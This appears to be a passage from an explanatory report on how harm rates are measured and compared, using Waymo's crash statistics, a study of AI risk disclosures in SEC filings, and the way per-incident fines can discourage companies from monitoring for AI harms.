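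Human drivers generally have to tell the police only about injuries or damage above a threshold, often $1,000, and many leave crashes unreported to protect their insurance premiums. Waymo cites federal estimates that 32% of injury crashes and 60% of crashes with only property damage go unreported to police, although elsewhere on the same page it gives the second figure as 69.7%. The higher figure raises the estimated number of property-damage crashes for each one reported from 2.5 to 3.3. For injury crashes, the ratio is about 1.5.

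Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an independent body funded by insurers, accounted for the difference by removing minor events from the companies' logs. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compares federal reports with state databases of police-reported crashes. The researchers kept a crash only if they judged that a reasonable person would have called the police, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). They counted any crash that set off an airbag, for example, but not one in which somebody complained of pain and then left. Only 22% of the 736 crashes with the automation engaged met this standard.

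On that basis, Waymo's cars crashed 68% less often per mile than human drivers between 2021 and 2024. If the 22% share also holds for Waymo's driverless crashes alone, counting every logged contact would have made Waymo's crash rate about 45% higher than the human rate.

### Adjusting the human benchmark

Waymo instead compares itself with people mainly on crashes serious enough to appear in both kinds of record. Its human benchmark comes from police reports and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. Waymo then makes two adjustments:

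- It gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, because crash rates differ greatly between areas. Its benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco but 2.49 in Los Angeles.
- It raises the number of human injury crashes to allow for the estimated 32% that nobody reports.

The table gives the results for the 271.3 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver through June 2026.

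| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference | Correction for unreported human crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | 32% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% | None |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo vehicle | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% | None |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | None |

The correction for unreported injuries changes the size of the difference but not its direction. If Waymo made the correction by dividing the reported human rate by 0.68, the uncorrected benchmark would be 2.56 per million miles and the difference would be 74%. The airbag rows show a large difference without this correction, and any unreported human crashes would make it larger.

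Waymo's advantage over human drivers tends to be greater for more serious crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises an early Waymo study by Kusano and colleagues, which found 55% fewer police-reported crashes and 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles. The equivalent IIHS figures are 68% and 81%. Waymo's cars may be particularly good at avoiding severe crashes, but some of the pattern probably arises because minor crashes by human drivers are missing from the benchmark.

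IIHS found that Waymo's reduction in police-reportable crashes was only 35% in San Francisco, compared with 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles. Yet Waymo's more recent data show a larger reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco (90%) than in either of the other cities. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the 35% figure may come from inconsistencies in which crashes reach the police. Waymo (2025) no longer shows police-reported crashes on its main display, citing widespread under-reporting of minor crashes in California. The reason is sound, but the change also made a less favourable comparison less visible, although the figures can still be downloaded.

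Insurance claims provide a useful check because they do not depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study by Di Lillo and colleagues in which Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re collaborated on the study, which covered 25 million miles. A person whose car has been hit has a financial reason to file a claim whether or not the other car had a human driver, so claims records should miss fewer minor crashes than police records do.

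### Criticism of the Waymo comparison

One objection is that a driverless car has fewer people in it to injure, and sometimes none. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone involved in a crash, including pedestrians and people in other cars. Its airbags also deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and the reduction in airbag crashes is as large as the reduction in injuries.

Critics can also object that the benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers and older cars. Waymo says it wants to measure its effect on existing traffic, and that nobody has the mileage data needed to calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers. The Swiss Re study found that Waymo still had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than people driving recent models.

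The results apply to limited conditions. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance, and Waymo's comparison excludes freeways and includes almost no driving in snow. The figure for serious injury or death is also less precise than it looks, because it is based on about three crashes, compared with the 58 predicted by the benchmark. Allowing only for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles to give a separate result for deaths.

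The main weakness for comparisons over time is that Waymo pools the miles driven by all its software versions, so a reduction of 82% since the start does not show whether the newest version is better or worse than the one before it. Raw federal counts do not show this either. Since the 2025 amendment, companies no longer have to report some minor contacts, so reports could fall after that date with no change in driving.

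Comparisons between companies are harder still. The federal order requires companies to report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. IIHS counted 89 police-reportable crashes for Waymo, 50 for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, but could calculate a rate only for Waymo. Teoh has asked the federal regulator to record injuries on the scale police use, which would make future comparisons easier.

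The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Waymo welcomed the IIHS study as confirmation of its own results. IIHS chose the crashes and benchmark independently, but the study still relies on Waymo's mileage. Together, the injury, airbag and insurance results are strong evidence that Waymo's cars are in far fewer serious crashes than human drivers on the same kinds of street, but much weaker evidence about minor crashes.

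### What companies tell investors

A regulator might try to compare companies using their own documents. Companies with shares listed in the United States must file regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that include risks a reasonable investor would consider important. In November 2026, Allmendinger and colleagues examined whether these filings cover the harms in public incident databases. They sorted incidents and 18,229 filings by 328 companies into the same 24 types of risk. For 1,901 incidents, they could compare a company's filings from before and after it.

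| Did the company's filings mention this type of risk? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only afterwards | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither before nor after | 950 | 50.0% |

The filings covered 67% of system failures, such as false output and security flaws, but only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation and damage to the news media. Companies themselves reported 33 of the incidents, or 1.7%. Allmendinger and colleagues attribute the pattern to the purpose of the filings, because a harm to the public may cost the company nothing.

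The share of incidents whose risk type was missing fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. This may reflect the spread of general warnings, which cover many kinds of incident, rather than greater candor about particular harms. The share of S&P 500 companies that named AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. Of the 845 incidents with a warning both before and after, only 23 led a company to add details of the incident to its warning.

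Differences between companies are equally hard to interpret. Tesla had already disclosed the relevant risk for 93% of its incidents, compared with 41% for Meta and about 5% (8 of 150) for Amazon. Ranking companies by how many AI risks they disclose could make Tesla look more dangerous than Amazon because Tesla warns investors about its driver-assistance features. Similarly, Allmendinger and colleagues cite research that found warnings about cyberattacks became less closely related to later breaches after SEC guidance in 2011 encouraged companies to include them whatever their exposure.

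The study's incidents come mostly from news reports, and it leaves out companies with no SEC filings, including OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet. Language models did most of the sorting, although they agreed closely with a human coder on a sample of 100 incidents. Matching by risk type is generous because even a vague warning counts as coverage. The filings don't include the number of harms or the exposure, so they can't be used to calculate a harm rate.

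### Penalties that discourage looking

Surveillance bias is more damaging when money depends on the recorded rate. *Patient Safety Indicator-12 Rarely Identifies Problems with Quality of Care* explains that the clot rate is part of a safety score used in programmes that affect up to 2% of a hospital's Medicare payments. A hospital can improve its score by preventing clots, or by ordering fewer scans and so detecting fewer of them.

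An AI company would face the same choice if a regulator fined it for each recorded harm. With a hypothetical fine of $10,000, the company in the illustration would pay $810,000 with its old monitor and about $2.3 million with the new one, for the same amount of harm. Even if it halved the harm, it would pay about $1.2 million with the new monitor, which is still more than it paid with the old one.

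Safe harbours, such as the one GovAI proposes, try to remove this penalty. Trout and colleagues recommend mandatory disclosure of severe incidents and a voluntary, anonymised database modelled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Anonymity makes it easier to admit mistakes, but prevents outsiders from calculating any one company's harm rate. Safe harbours also protect companies that report what they find, but give the others no reason to start looking.

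Public pressure can also reduce harm. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research finding that injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. Such disclosure is most likely to work where injuries are hard to conceal. An AI company controls both the monitor and the log, so it can more easily lower the recorded count without preventing any harm.

The rules for driverless cars suggest a way to keep pressure on companies while encouraging them to report candidly. IIHS says that companies are more likely than ordinary drivers to report every qualifying crash, because breaking the reporting rules would put their business at risk. Since the penalty is for hiding a crash, companies have a reason to record more. An AI regulator could likewise reserve its heaviest fines for harms that a company failed to report and an outside audit found. It could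 also grade companies on their efforts to detect harm, measured for example by the share of traffic they monitor. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, seems to do something similar. In *What do you do when evidence changes?*, the commission's Daniel Castillo says its blood clot measures mostly check whether patients received preventive treatment.

### Questions to ask about a published rate

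- **What did the company count?** The definition should include the minimum severity and any exclusions. Waymo, for instance, leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, and those in which its car was properly parked, to match how police records count vehicles.
- **Over what exposure?** The denominator should cover the same period, places and uses as the harms.
- **Who looked, and how hard?** A rate from a monitor that reads all traffic is not comparable with one from user complaints.
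- **Did anyone sample the unflagged cases?** If so, the company should give the number of cases, how it drew them and how many were harmful.
- **What has changed since the last figure?** A new monitor, reporting rule or severity scale can each move the rate, so the company should recalculate the old figure by the new method or publish both versions for an overlapping period.
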